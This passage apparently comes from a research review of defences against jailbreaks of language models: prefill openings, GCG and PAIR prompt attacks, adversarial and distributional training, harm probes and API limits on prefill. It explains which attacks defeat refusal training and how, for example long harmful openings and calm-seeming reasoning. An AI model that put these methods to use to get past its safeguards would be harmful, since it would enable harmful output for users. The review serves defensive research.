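2. A separate guard model labels every token of the reasoning as safe or unsafe so far. When two tokens in a row are unsafe, the method cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores what came before the cut, together with that token.
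3. Later training steps begin from the stored openings, with a reward for ending safely. The store holds 256 openings and discards the oldest first.

With this method, the attacks change as the model does, as they do in adversarial training on images but not in training on fixed openings. It also gives weight to rare mistakes, because training starts the model from an opening once it is in the store. However, the method only finds openings that the model writes at least occasionally, whereas an adversary can prefill any opening.

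Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could recover after starting from unsafe reasoning collected on WildJailbreak and cut to various lengths. The table gives the share of safe answers for the shortest openings and for the complete unsafe reasoning. The RECAP figures come from their own reproduction because the original code was not yet public.

| Model and opening | Original | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
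|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B, 50 tokens | 13.7% | 31.3% | 38.9% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B, complete | 8.4% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B, 50 tokens | 17.9% | 52.8% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B, complete | 13.0% | 22.0% | 40.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 50 tokens | 7.5% | 56.6% | 60.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, complete | 2.8% | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

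Self-ReSET does best throughout. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 106 to 131 openings per model, which would give a standard error of around 4 points, but most of the gaps are much larger. It is less certain that Self-ReSET does better because it uses the model's own openings. It starts from a stored opening whenever it has one, so it may practise recovery more often than RECAP. Its openings also stop just where the reasoning turns unsafe, which should make recovery easier to learn. A fair test would give both methods the same number of openings, cut in the same way.

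RECAP's scores here are far below those Peng and colleagues report. On the distilled Llama-8B, 40.7% of answers were safe after complete unsafe reasoning, compared with 98.1% in their test. Differences in the reproduction may explain part of this, but the attacks also differ. Peng and colleagues combined unsafe reasoning with a plainly harmful request, which the model could still recognize as harmful. The WildJailbreak requests used here are disguised, so the adversary controls both the prompt $\tilde x$ and the opening $w$, as in the full min-max objective. Good results against each kind of attack separately don't guarantee good results against both together.

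Openings that don't look harmful remain a serious problem. The H-CoT attack hides a dangerous request inside calm, reasonable-sounding thoughts. Self-ReSET gave safe answers to 23.5% of these attacks on the distilled Qwen-7B and 37% on the distilled Llama-8B. The other methods reached at most 3% and 10.5%, so this is a real improvement, but most attacks still succeeded. The guard model may be one cause. In a check on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, nearly all those it flagged were unsafe, but it missed about a third of the unsafe ones. Reasoning it misses never enters the store, so the model being trained gets no practice in recovering from it.

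## Experiments with adversarial prompts: training attacks against unseen attacks

An adversary who can't write the opening of a reply can still rewrite the prompt, and there are far more ways to do so than any training run could cover. Developers therefore train against one or two attacks and hope that the model will withstand the rest. Several groups have tested this approach since 2024. Their models usually resist the attack used in training and often some others, but a different kind of prompt can still jailbreak most of them.

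### Attacks on tokens, embeddings and activations

The main methods share most of their loss function. An attack turns a harmful request $x$ into an altered prompt $\tilde x$, and training then minimizes

$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid\tilde x)+\log\pi_\theta(h\mid\tilde x),$$

where $r$ is a refusal and $h$ a harmful answer. The first term rewards refusing and the second penalizes the harmful answer. Most methods add the ordinary loss on harmless instructions to prevent constant refusal. The attack usually looks for the $\tilde x$ that makes $h$ most likely, without trying to make $r$ less likely. As in the method of Lyu and colleagues, attacker and defender therefore optimize slightly different scores.

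R2D2, introduced in 2024 with the HarmBench benchmark, uses GCG to optimize a suffix of tokens for each harmful training request. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is slow, counting 2,570 passes through the model for each attacked example even though R2D2 runs only five steps of the search.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks the model by adding a small vector to the embedding of every prompt token and adjusting these vectors in ten gradient steps, which takes 20 passes. A variant called CAPO changes the loss so that training needs no harmless data. It aims to make the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ times what it was in the original model, or about 7.4 times with $\beta=0.25$. The loss rises again if the model goes beyond this target, which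 discourages it from drifting towards constant refusal.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model while attacking its activations, the numbers that a network computes between its layers. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used an attack that raises the loss on the desired answer, without a specific harmful target. They hoped to protect models against failures that nobody had thought of, but did not test attacks on refusals. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the attack a harmful answer to aim for and let it alter the prompt's activations at four layers at once.

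MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025) combines token attacks with embedding attacks. Its training prompts include paraphrases of harmful requests, and its loss is again the difference between the two log-probabilities above.

### Uneven protection

Robustness from training against one attack can be narrow. Xhonneux and colleagues tested R2D2 on 40 HarmBench requests. GCG, the attack used in its training, never succeeded, but PAIR, which rephrases the request, succeeded on 60% of them according to their results table and 40% according to their text.

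The R2D2 model had also become sensitive to phrasing. HarmBench requests are mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The model refused such commands even when they only asked for a story, yet it answered some harmful requests that began with "Could you please". When the 40 requests were made more polite, with no optimization, it gave harmful answers to 5 of them. The automatic judge missed several harmful answers in this test, so the true number may be higher.

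CAT did better overall, but its protection varied by model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training.

| Model | GCG before | GCG after | PAIR before | PAIR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 90% | 77.5% |

The drop in GCG's success is good evidence that robustness to altered embeddings carries over to real tokens. The drop also depends on using the embedding attack during training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss, GCG's success rate fell by 52.5 percentage points with the attack, but by only 2.5 points when they left the prompts unaltered.

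Training against even a single-step change to embeddings lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points. Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting in image models, but GCG is very different from the attack used in training, so such overfitting would probably have been visible here.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks on Llama-3-8B. They compared plain refusal training with refusal training that included attacks on the model's embeddings and activations. None of the test attacks appeared in training.

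| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefill | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, a gradient-guided token search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The prefill result is the most interesting because training altered only the prompt's activations, yet attacks that prefilled a harmful opening succeeded half as often as they did after refusal training alone. The comparison doesn't include a Llama-3 model trained only on embedding attacks, so we can't tell how much the latent attacks contributed. The team estimates that false positives may account for most of the recorded attack successes in some cases, so true success rates could be lower throughout.

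Training against one attack can also make a model weaker against others. When Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier for one epoch against small pixel changes, its accuracy under 18 other kinds of attack tended to fall as training went on. *Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022) reports a similar effect in small text classifiers, where larger steps in the training attack raised accuracy under one word-substitution attack and lowered it under two others.

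Circuit breakers, which redirect a model's internal representations of harmful content, also give uneven protection, even though they involve no adversarial training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured how much circuit breakers reduce the success rates of 13 attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the reduction ranged from 24% for an attack spread over several turns of conversation to 100% for an attack that uses ciphers. For an attack that splits requests into harmless-looking parts, the reduction was 97% on Llama but only 23% on Mistral.

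### Two sources of robust error

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for these gaps. They describe the ideal goal of training as minimizing

$$\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,h)\sim\tilde q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,h;\theta)\big],$$

where $\tilde q$ is the distribution of prompts and harmful answers in natural language. The robust loss $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ is the highest loss over the allowed changes to the prompt's embeddings. Real training can fall short of this goal in two ways. The search may miss the worst change to a given prompt, or the training set may leave out many of the prompts that people could write. In their view, earlier methods concentrated on the search and neglected coverage.

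A GCG suffix usually exploits the quirks of one model and rarely works on others. Natural wording that tends to come before a harmful answer should work on many models, because they all learned from similar text. Hu and colleagues collected attack prompts on Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models, two of which already had defences. The naturally worded prompts transferred much better than those from GCG or from random changes to spelling.

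To improve coverage, they train on prompts from a generator. Let $p(x\mid h)$ be the generator's distribution of prompts for a harmful answer $h$, and let $\mathcal R_{\text{gen}}$ be the average robust loss on those prompts. Their theorem assumes that the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. It also assumes that, averaged over harmful answers, the total variation distance between the real distribution of prompts and the generator's is at most $\varepsilon$. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. Then

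$$|\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal R_{\text{gen}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The proof takes one harmful answer at a time. The two average losses for that answer differ by

$$\Big|\sum_x\big(\tilde q(x\mid h)-p(x\mid h)\big)\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,h;\theta)\Big|\le M\sum_x\big|\tilde q(x\mid h)-p(x\mid h)\big|,$$

and the last sum is twice the total variation distance. Averaging over harmful answers gives the bound. For example, with losses between $-5$ and 5 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1.

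For real text, $\varepsilon$ is probably much larger than 0.1. Two coins that land heads 50% and 60% of the time have a total variation distance of 0.1 on a single toss but almost 0.7 on 100 tosses. Small differences between real and generated text add up over a prompt in the same way. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, the bound approaches $2M$, which is trivial because two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ can't differ by more. Hu and colleagues do not estimate $\varepsilon$, so the theorem supports the idea that a better generator helps, but it does not give a useful guarantee.

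### Training on generated prompts

Hu and colleagues generate prompts with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. An ordinary chatbot writes from left to right, so it can continue a prompt but can't easily work backwards from an answer. A diffusion language model can fill in missing tokens in any order, so they can start with a harmful answer and have the model write prompts that might have led to it.

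They did this for 100 harmful behaviours, HarmBench's term for the tasks its requests describe. For each one they generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts. The combination is called distributional adversarial training (DAT).

The test used 100 behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, and five attacks. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, 1,000 attempts with random changes to spelling and capitals, 1,000 attempts with the plain request, and 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. An attack counted as successful if any of its attempts worked. The last column gives the share of behaviours for which at least one of the five attacks succeeded. All results are for Llama-3-8B.

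| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random spelling | Plain request | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

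After continuous training, GCG succeeded on 4% of behaviours and the generated prompts on 88%. Someone who had tested only GCG would have concluded that the model was nearly secure. The large number of attempts partly explains the 88%. If the attempts were independent, an average success rate of 0.2% per prompt would be enough. But the model withstood 1,000 attempts with random spelling and 1,000 with the plain request, so the wording of the generated prompts must matter.

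The row for generated prompts only is the best evidence that the two sources of error are separate. That model was trained on the same kind of prompts as DAT, but without changes to their embeddings. It resisted generated prompts well but had almost no resistance to random spelling. Continuous training on the original requests protected better against random spelling than against generated prompts. DAT combined the strengths of both and reduced the share of behaviours broken by at least one attack to 36%, compared with 77% for MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the shares were 18% for DAT and 75% for MixAT.

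The comparison favours DAT, because Hu and colleagues wrote DAT's training prompts with the same method as one of the five test attacks, which the other defences had not seen in training. On the other four attacks, DAT was about as robust as CAT on Llama-3. It did better on Qwen, where PAIR succeeded on 0% of behaviours after DAT and 14% after CAT, so some of the benefit seems to extend to other attacks. Hu and colleagues also identify requests in the past tense and in other languages as typical gaps in coverage, but neither is among the five test attacks.

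### The number and quality of prompts

Hu and colleagues then varied the number of generated training prompts per behaviour. The generated test prompts broke 54% of behaviours after training with one prompt per behaviour, and 22% after training with 16. The main comparison gives 32% for the same attack, also with 16 training prompts, so a 10-point difference between two runs is weak evidence of a real effect, but the fall from 54% to 22% is much larger.

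Replacing the original HarmBench request with a single generated prompt lowered attack success from CAT's 88% to 54%, so some of the benefit came from the kind of prompt rather than the number. If the later improvement follows a power law, each doubling of the number of prompts removes about a fifth of the remaining successes, and reaching 5% would take roughly 1,500 prompts per behaviour. This is a rough extrapolation from two endpoints, but it suggests that robustness to reworded requests needs a lot of varied data, as robustness does for images.

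Strictly, the result doesn't test Hu and colleagues' theorem, although they see it as supporting evidence. The distance $\varepsilon$ is a property of the generator, so it is the same whether one draws a single prompt or 16. Drawing more prompts gives a better estimate of $\mathcal R_{\text{gen}}$, which the theorem treats as known. Picking the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 also changes the distribution, so training doesn't minimize $\mathcal R_{\text{gen}}$ itself.

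A control experiment used another model, trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour. These prompts seldom drew a harmful answer even from an undefended model. With both models adjusted to answer harmless requests equally often, the generated test prompts succeeded on 61% of behaviours after training on the least effective prompts, compared with 22% after training on the most effective ones. Training on one effective prompt per behaviour gave a success rate of 54%, which was also lower than the rate after training on 16 ineffective ones. So the amount of data alone does not explain the improvement.

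According to Hu and colleagues, the good prompts work because they are typical of natural text that leads to harm. But they selected prompts by how well each one worked on the target model, so the good prompts were also the hardest training examples. Many of the bad ones may not have asked for anything harmful, and a model learns little from refusing those. A better control would compare natural and unnatural prompts that are equally effective. Results for MixAT give some support to the idea that natural wording matters, since it trains partly on GCG attacks and the generated prompts still succeeded on 77% of behaviours.

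### Giving hard examples more weight

If hard examples are the useful ones, training could give them more weight. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called WARDEN, which leaves the attack unchanged and replaces the plain average of the losses with a worst-case average. WARDEN is a form of distributionally robust optimization, in which an adversary may shift weight between training examples as long as the new weights stay close to equal.

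Let $P$ give every example in a batch the same weight and let $Q$ be the adversary's weights. He maximizes the average loss under $Q$, with the KL divergence between $Q$ and $P$ limited to $\rho$ and a small extra penalty $\kappa$ on that divergence. Convex duality turns this search over all possible weights into a problem with a single unknown, $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\left\{\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\!\left(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right\}.$$

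Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ after the attack, and $\lambda$ acts as a price for moving away from equal weights. For a total price $\tau=\lambda+\kappa$, which works like a temperature, the adversary's best weights are

$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}.$$

If four examples have losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0, and $\tau=1$, the exponentials are about 1.105 for each easy example and 20.09 for the hard one, which add up to 23.40. The hard example gets $20.09/23.40$, or about 86% of the weight, compared with 25% in a plain average. It would get 31% at $\tau=10$ and more than 99% at $\tau=0.5$.

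The limit $\rho$ prevents the most extreme weights. The 86% weight in this example corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.82, but most of the experiments used much smaller limits, often 0.1. A limit of 0.1 caps the hard example's weight at about 46%, which corresponds to a temperature near 3.1. WARDEN either learns $\lambda$ along with the model's parameters or solves for the best $\lambda$ at every step.

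WARDEN helped most with models that the original training had left vulnerable. The table gives success rates averaged over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. The WARDEN results are for the version that solves for $\lambda$.

| Model and training | Without WARDEN | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% |
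| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% |

The test set had only 40 requests, so each one changes GCG's success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Differences between training runs can be much larger than that. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests with the publicly released CAT model and on 22.5% when Zhang, Birrell and colleagues repeated the training. Adding WARDEN to their own run reduced this to 17.5%, a much smaller change than the difference between the two CAT models. The large improvements for CAPO are more convincing, but confirming the small ones would require several training runs and more requests. Some improvements also came with more refusals of harmless requests.

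Putting more weight on hard examples helped only up to a point. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, the average attack success rate was lowest at a limit of about 0.1, and larger limits made the model easier to break. A batch contains few examples, and a high loss on one may reflect an odd prompt or a poor example answer. *INSEP* similarly found little benefit in an exact search for the worst training examples. Both results suggest that training refusals on varied, moderately hard examples may work better than training on the single worst one.

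WARDEN cannot make up for prompts missing from the training set. Its adversary can only reweight the prompts already there, because giving any weight to a prompt outside the set makes the KL divergence infinite. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks. They did not test WARDEN on prompts generated by a diffusion model, which broke 88% of behaviours after ordinary continuous training.

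### A generalization gap or overfitting?

The evidence is strongest for overfitting to the attack. R2D2 withstood GCG but failed against PAIR, and continuous training also failed against generated prompts. In both cases, the model performed well on new requests as long as the attack resembled the one used in training.

Hu and colleagues call the same failure a generalization gap. They treat every prompt as a separate example drawn from natural language and allow the adversary to change only its embeddings, so a reworded request is a new example that the training set happened to miss. In the min-max objective for refusals, the example is the underlying request $x$, and the threat set $\mathcal A(x)$ contains every rewording $\tilde x$. Under this definition, the failure is overfitting to the attack, because training searched only a small part of the threat set. The second description fits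 an adversary better, since an adversary picks the wording that works rather than drawing prompts at random. Under either description, training on a wider range of prompts should help.

DAT also seems to leave a robust generalization gap in the narrower sense, where the attack stays the same and only the requests are new. After DAT, prompts from the same method still succeeded on 32% of the JailbreakBench behaviours, and more training prompts per behaviour reduced the failures. But Hu and colleagues do not report how often such prompts succeed on the training behaviours. If that rate were also near 32%, the model would have failed to learn the task, and there would be no gap. The steady benefit of more data makes a gap likely, but its size is unknown.

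A non-exhaustive literature search found no direct evidence for or against robust overfitting over time in models learning to refuse adversarial prompts, because no study it found plots robust loss on new requests against training epochs. The published training curves for WARDEN show only the loss on training data. The 2022 study of text classifiers tested robust accuracy after each epoch and found that it tended to rise slowly, but those models were learning to label text, not to refuse. The curves of Zhao and colleagues track attack success over ten epochs, but for harmful openings.

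Most of these training runs may have been too short for the effect to appear. Hu and colleagues trained for six epochs, and Xhonneux and colleagues trained for two to five with CAT and 20 with CAPO. The CIFAR-10 classifiers declined only after 90 to 120 views per image. The gradual learning-rate schedule that Xhonneux and colleagues used would not rule out overfitting, since Rice and colleagues found that smoother schedules only made robust error rise more smoothly.

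The experiment with one prompt per behaviour could be an exception. Hu and colleagues kept the number of weight updates equal across the models in their main comparison. If they did so here too, the model with 16 prompts per behaviour was trained on each prompt six times, while the model with one was trained on it about 96 times, which is within the range where image classifiers start to lose robustness. The single-prompt model's 54% failure rate could then come partly from too much repetition, and an earlier checkpoint might have done better.

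Testing this would take fairly few resources, because researchers could try the same 1,024 generated prompts per behaviour on every checkpoint, for both training and new behaviours.

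## Tests of finished models with long harmful openings

Apart from the tests on reasoning models, the prefill attacks described so far used at most 100 tokens, but an adversary can write far more. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested finished models from several developers with openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Two of the models had been trained on recovery examples.

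### Refusal rates at different depths

Well-trained models rarely write long harmful answers, so Zhang and colleagues took them from a model they had deliberately misaligned. This model answered every harmful request in AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongReject and HEx-PHI, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. To test a depth of $d$ tokens, the team started the tested model's reply with the first $d$ tokens of an answer, let the model continue, and searched its next 50 tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

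On AdvBench, harmful openings of 25 tokens cut most models' refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, and longer openings brought them close to zero. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) refused less than 25% of the time at 100 tokens, and its rate fell towards 0–15% with longer openings. The models trained on recovery examples refused most often, but at 500 tokens they still refused only about 40% of the time on average.

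As in the tests by Lyu and colleagues, scoring by refusal phrases can be wrong in either direction. It also counts a model that starts refusing after 60 tokens as a failure. These errors could shift the 40% by a fair amount, but they are unlikely to explain the drop from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

The longest openings matter less for security than shorter ones. An adversary who can supply a 2,500-token opening already has about two thirds of a typical answer and hardly needs the model, whereas a 500-token opening is about a seventh of one. Short openings are also easier to obtain. Zhang and colleagues found that 100 to 200 tokens of generic text could get past Sonnet 4's refusals, and the model then wrote the detailed part itself.

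### Beyond the trained depth

The two recovery-trained models are versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B made with the method of Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples cut off the harmful answer within its first 100 tokens. A 500-token opening is five times as long as the longest in those examples. Gemma refused about 90% of the time at 100 tokens and 56% at 500. If the overall average of 40% at 500 tokens weights both models equally, Llama-2 refused about a quarter of the time at that length. The Llama-2 model that Lyu and colleagues trained on 50-token openings began to show a similar decline at 75 and 100 tokens.

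Zhang and colleagues do not give a trained depth for Sonnet 4. They call the model strongly deep-aligned, but its refusal rate is low after a 100-token opening. Its training may have covered only short openings, or it may have covered longer ones but not worked well.

Image classifiers also lose robustness when an attack can make larger changes than it made in training. Some of that decline is unavoidable because the larger set of allowed changes includes all the smaller ones, so the highest loss over it can't be lower. The depth test has no such built-in decline because it uses only one opening per request at each depth. A 500-token opening gives the model more evidence of harm than a 100-token one, so a model that had learned to stop whenever its reply is harmful should do at least as well on the longer opening. Gemma did much worse, so it probably learned something narrower.

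The square-root bound for suffixes had suggested that training on short attacks could go a long way. In that bound, the error depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. Training on openings of up to 100 tokens and testing on 500 gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{500}}{100}\approx0.22,$$

which is the same ratio as training and testing on suffixes of 20 tokens. If openings followed the same rule with similar constants, a 500-token opening would be an easy case, and it clearly isn't. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns linear regression and gives only an upper bound. When an attack becomes five times as long, the bound allows the part of the error that depends on the attack to grow 25-fold, while Gemma's failures grew a little more than fourfold, from 10% to 44%.

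Training the same model to two depths would be a better test. Under the square-root rule, doubling the trained depth should quadruple the depth at which refusals fall to 50%. If depth behaves like the size of a pixel change, and robustness fades at a fixed multiple of the trained size, doubling the trained depth should only double that 50% depth.

### Why long text may be harder to resist

Coherent harmful text differs from a bounded perturbation for at least two plausible reasons. Both are inferences, and the experiments so far don't distinguish between them.

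A perturbed image has a fixed budget of change, but by the Bayesian argument of Wolf and colleagues, each new sentence of a harmful answer makes it more likely that the text comes from a writer who complies. If a model predicts text well, its predictions will reflect this, so the chance of a refusal will keep falling as the answer gets longer unless training counteracts the effect at every length. A GCG suffix is mostly gibberish, so making it longer doesn't add coherent evidence about who is writing.

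The other reason is that recovery examples place all their refusals in the first 100 tokens of a reply, so a model could learn to break off early in a reply without learning to do so later. Ordinary instruction data also contains many long answers that continue to the end. Zhang and colleagues suspect that following instructions smoothly conflicts with refusing abruptly. To support this, they fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, and its refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10% after 50 updates.

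An experiment could test whether position or accumulated evidence is the problem by placing 450 tokens of harmless text on the same subject before 50 harmful tokens. The model should still fail to refuse if the problem is position, but if it is accumulated evidence, the model should recover about as often as it does after 50 harmful tokens alone.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that a model can recognize harm while writing a harmful answer. Chat software places a short header of special tokens before every reply to mark the start of the assistant's turn. In refusal training, the refusal usually comes directly after this header. The team inserted the header again partway through harmful replies and used it in two ways.

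In the simpler version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the new header. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the reply. Otherwise it discards them and the original reply continues. This requires no training.

The other version reads the model's activations at one of the header tokens, in a layer near the middle of the network. A linear probe, which is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, then estimates the probability of harm:

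$$\Pr(\text{harmful}\mid a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot a+b)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the vector of activations, and training adjusts only the weights $v$ and the constant $b$. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 600,000 points, taken every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. On held-out replies, it was more than 99.5% accurate across models. Probes that read the last token of the reply instead, without a new header, were consistently worse.

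The table compares the versions of Gemma-2-9B. The refusal rates are averages over the four benchmarks, and the attack success rates are averages over GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and a related attack called TAP on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | Success of prompt attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4% | 76.5% |
| Trained on recovery examples | 56% | 62.5% |
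| Original, header inserted again | 87% | 19.5% |
| Original, with linear probe | 99.9% | 2.0% |

The probe kept its refusal rate near 100% at 2,500 tokens, although it was trained on replies of at most 500 tokens. Networks that learn from short examples therefore do not always show the decline with depth. Recovery training, by contrast, barely helped Gemma against prompt attacks, and AutoDAN succeeded slightly more often after the training than before.

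### What the probe implies for capacity

These results make it unlikely that the models fail because they are too small. With identical weights, the original Gemma refuses 0.4% of the time when it has to continue the harmful reply and 87% when it gets a new header. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe adds only 4,097 parameters to a model of 8 billion. The network already computes nearly everything it needs to recognize these openings, but it ordinarily makes little use of that information when choosing the next token.

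Part of the effect may occur because a new header lets the model start a new reply to the harmful request, and it has learned to refuse at the start of a reply. It may be reacting to the request and paying little attention to the harmful text. But this can't explain the results on prompt attacks, where the disguised request had already got past the model's refusals at the start. Inserting the header later reduced AutoDAN's success rate on Gemma from 92% to 6%, so the harmful text must have contributed.

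The probe's accuracy may also be somewhat inflated. According to the main text, the harmful training replies came from public collections of conversations, but according to an appendix, they came from the misaligned model that also wrote the test openings. If the appendix is right, the probe could partly have learned to recognize that model's style. Style probably doesn't explain all of the accuracy, because the probe also caught harmful replies that the attacked models wrote themselves, and it flagged only 0.4% of Gemma's replies to the harmless questions in XSTest.

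More importantly, the test attacks were standard ones, which don't search for text that the probe misclassifies. The capacity theorems concern the worst input in a threat set. A probe that detects ordinary harmful text may still miss harmful text written to evade it, and resisting such text could require a larger or more complex classifier. The signal is also not entirely stable. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 1,000 batches of ordinary instructions, the probe still caught more than 99% of 100-token openings, but AutoDAN's success rate rose from 2% to between 34% and 44%, depending on the setup.

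For openings like those tested, the evidence suggests that training is the bottleneck. Recovery examples have to train the model, at every depth, to use information it already has when choosing the next token. That could require more varied examples but not more parameters.

### Defences built for other attacks

Two other refusal-training methods also make prefill attacks less successful, although neither uses recovery examples. Their results show how far protection against one threat can extend to another.

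*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* starts from the finding that a model's refusals often depend on a single direction in its activations, which many prompt attacks suppress. Its method finds such a direction, removes it from the activations, and fine-tunes the model until it refuses without it. It then finds the next direction and removes both, and so on for ten rounds. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, each activation vector $a$ becomes

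$$a-QQ^{\top}a$$

during training on harmful requests. The aim is a model with several independent ways to refuse.

For the prefill test, the study began each reply with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable answer. The average attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, as mentioned earlier, but results differed sharply between models. Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B stayed at or below 5.5%, while Llama3-8B stayed above 83%. Given the overall average, Llama2-7B must have averaged 25% or less.

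The same training made Llama3-8B robust to prompt attacks. Six of them succeeded on average only 0.5% of the time, and removing all ten directions raised the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. But a few tokens of agreement at the start of its reply still defeated it in most cases. Having many independent ways to begin a refusal evidently doesn't ensure that any of them works after the reply has begun. It isn't clear why the Gemma and Qwen models did so much better. The study suggests that some models may need training on prefilled openings.

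Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of the training data. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of a safe reply $y^+$ and an unsafe reply $y^-$. To rate the difficulty of a pair, they let the untrained model write its own reply $\hat y$ and compared the three texts:

$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^+})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^-}),$$

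where $e$ is a vector that represents a text's meaning and the cosine measures similarity. A high $m$ means that the model's own reply already resembles the safe one, so the pair is easy. Training goes through three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, the harder pairs join gradually, and after each stage the newly trained model becomes the reference against which DPO measures change.

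The team began with models whose safety training others had removed, so that all refusals came from the new training. The table gives success rates for a prefill attack that starts the reply with part of a harmful answer.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Gradual ordering, one stage | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
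| Three stages, random order within each | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| Three stages with gradual ordering | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

Averaged over the models, attacks succeed 23% of the time against the full method, compared with 45% against ordinary DPO. Gradual ordering and separate stages each account for about half of the improvement. Nearly all runs used the same number of training steps, and most of the differences are much larger than the variation between three random seeds. The stages may help partly because they reset the reference model. As the earlier comparison with DOOR showed, DPO learns more slowly once the safe reply has become more likely relative to the unsafe one, and a new reference restores the full learning signal.

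DPO can affect late tokens without recovery examples because its loss includes every token of the unsafe reply, each conditioned on the harmful text before it. Kumar and colleagues measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 after ordinary DPO, which makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 after staged training, which makes it about 8,000 times less likely. The prefill attack still succeeded on 15% to 29% of requests. Making one harmful continuation very unlikely leaves many others, and DPO doesn't teach the model what to write instead.

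### Limits on who may write the opening

A company that runs its own models can also refuse to accept prefilled replies. Anthropic used to recommend prefill in its documentation for controlling the format of an answer or keeping a role-playing character consistent, although it wasn't available with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefill, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, an April 2026 release note from the software company Agno. A request that prefills a reply from Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

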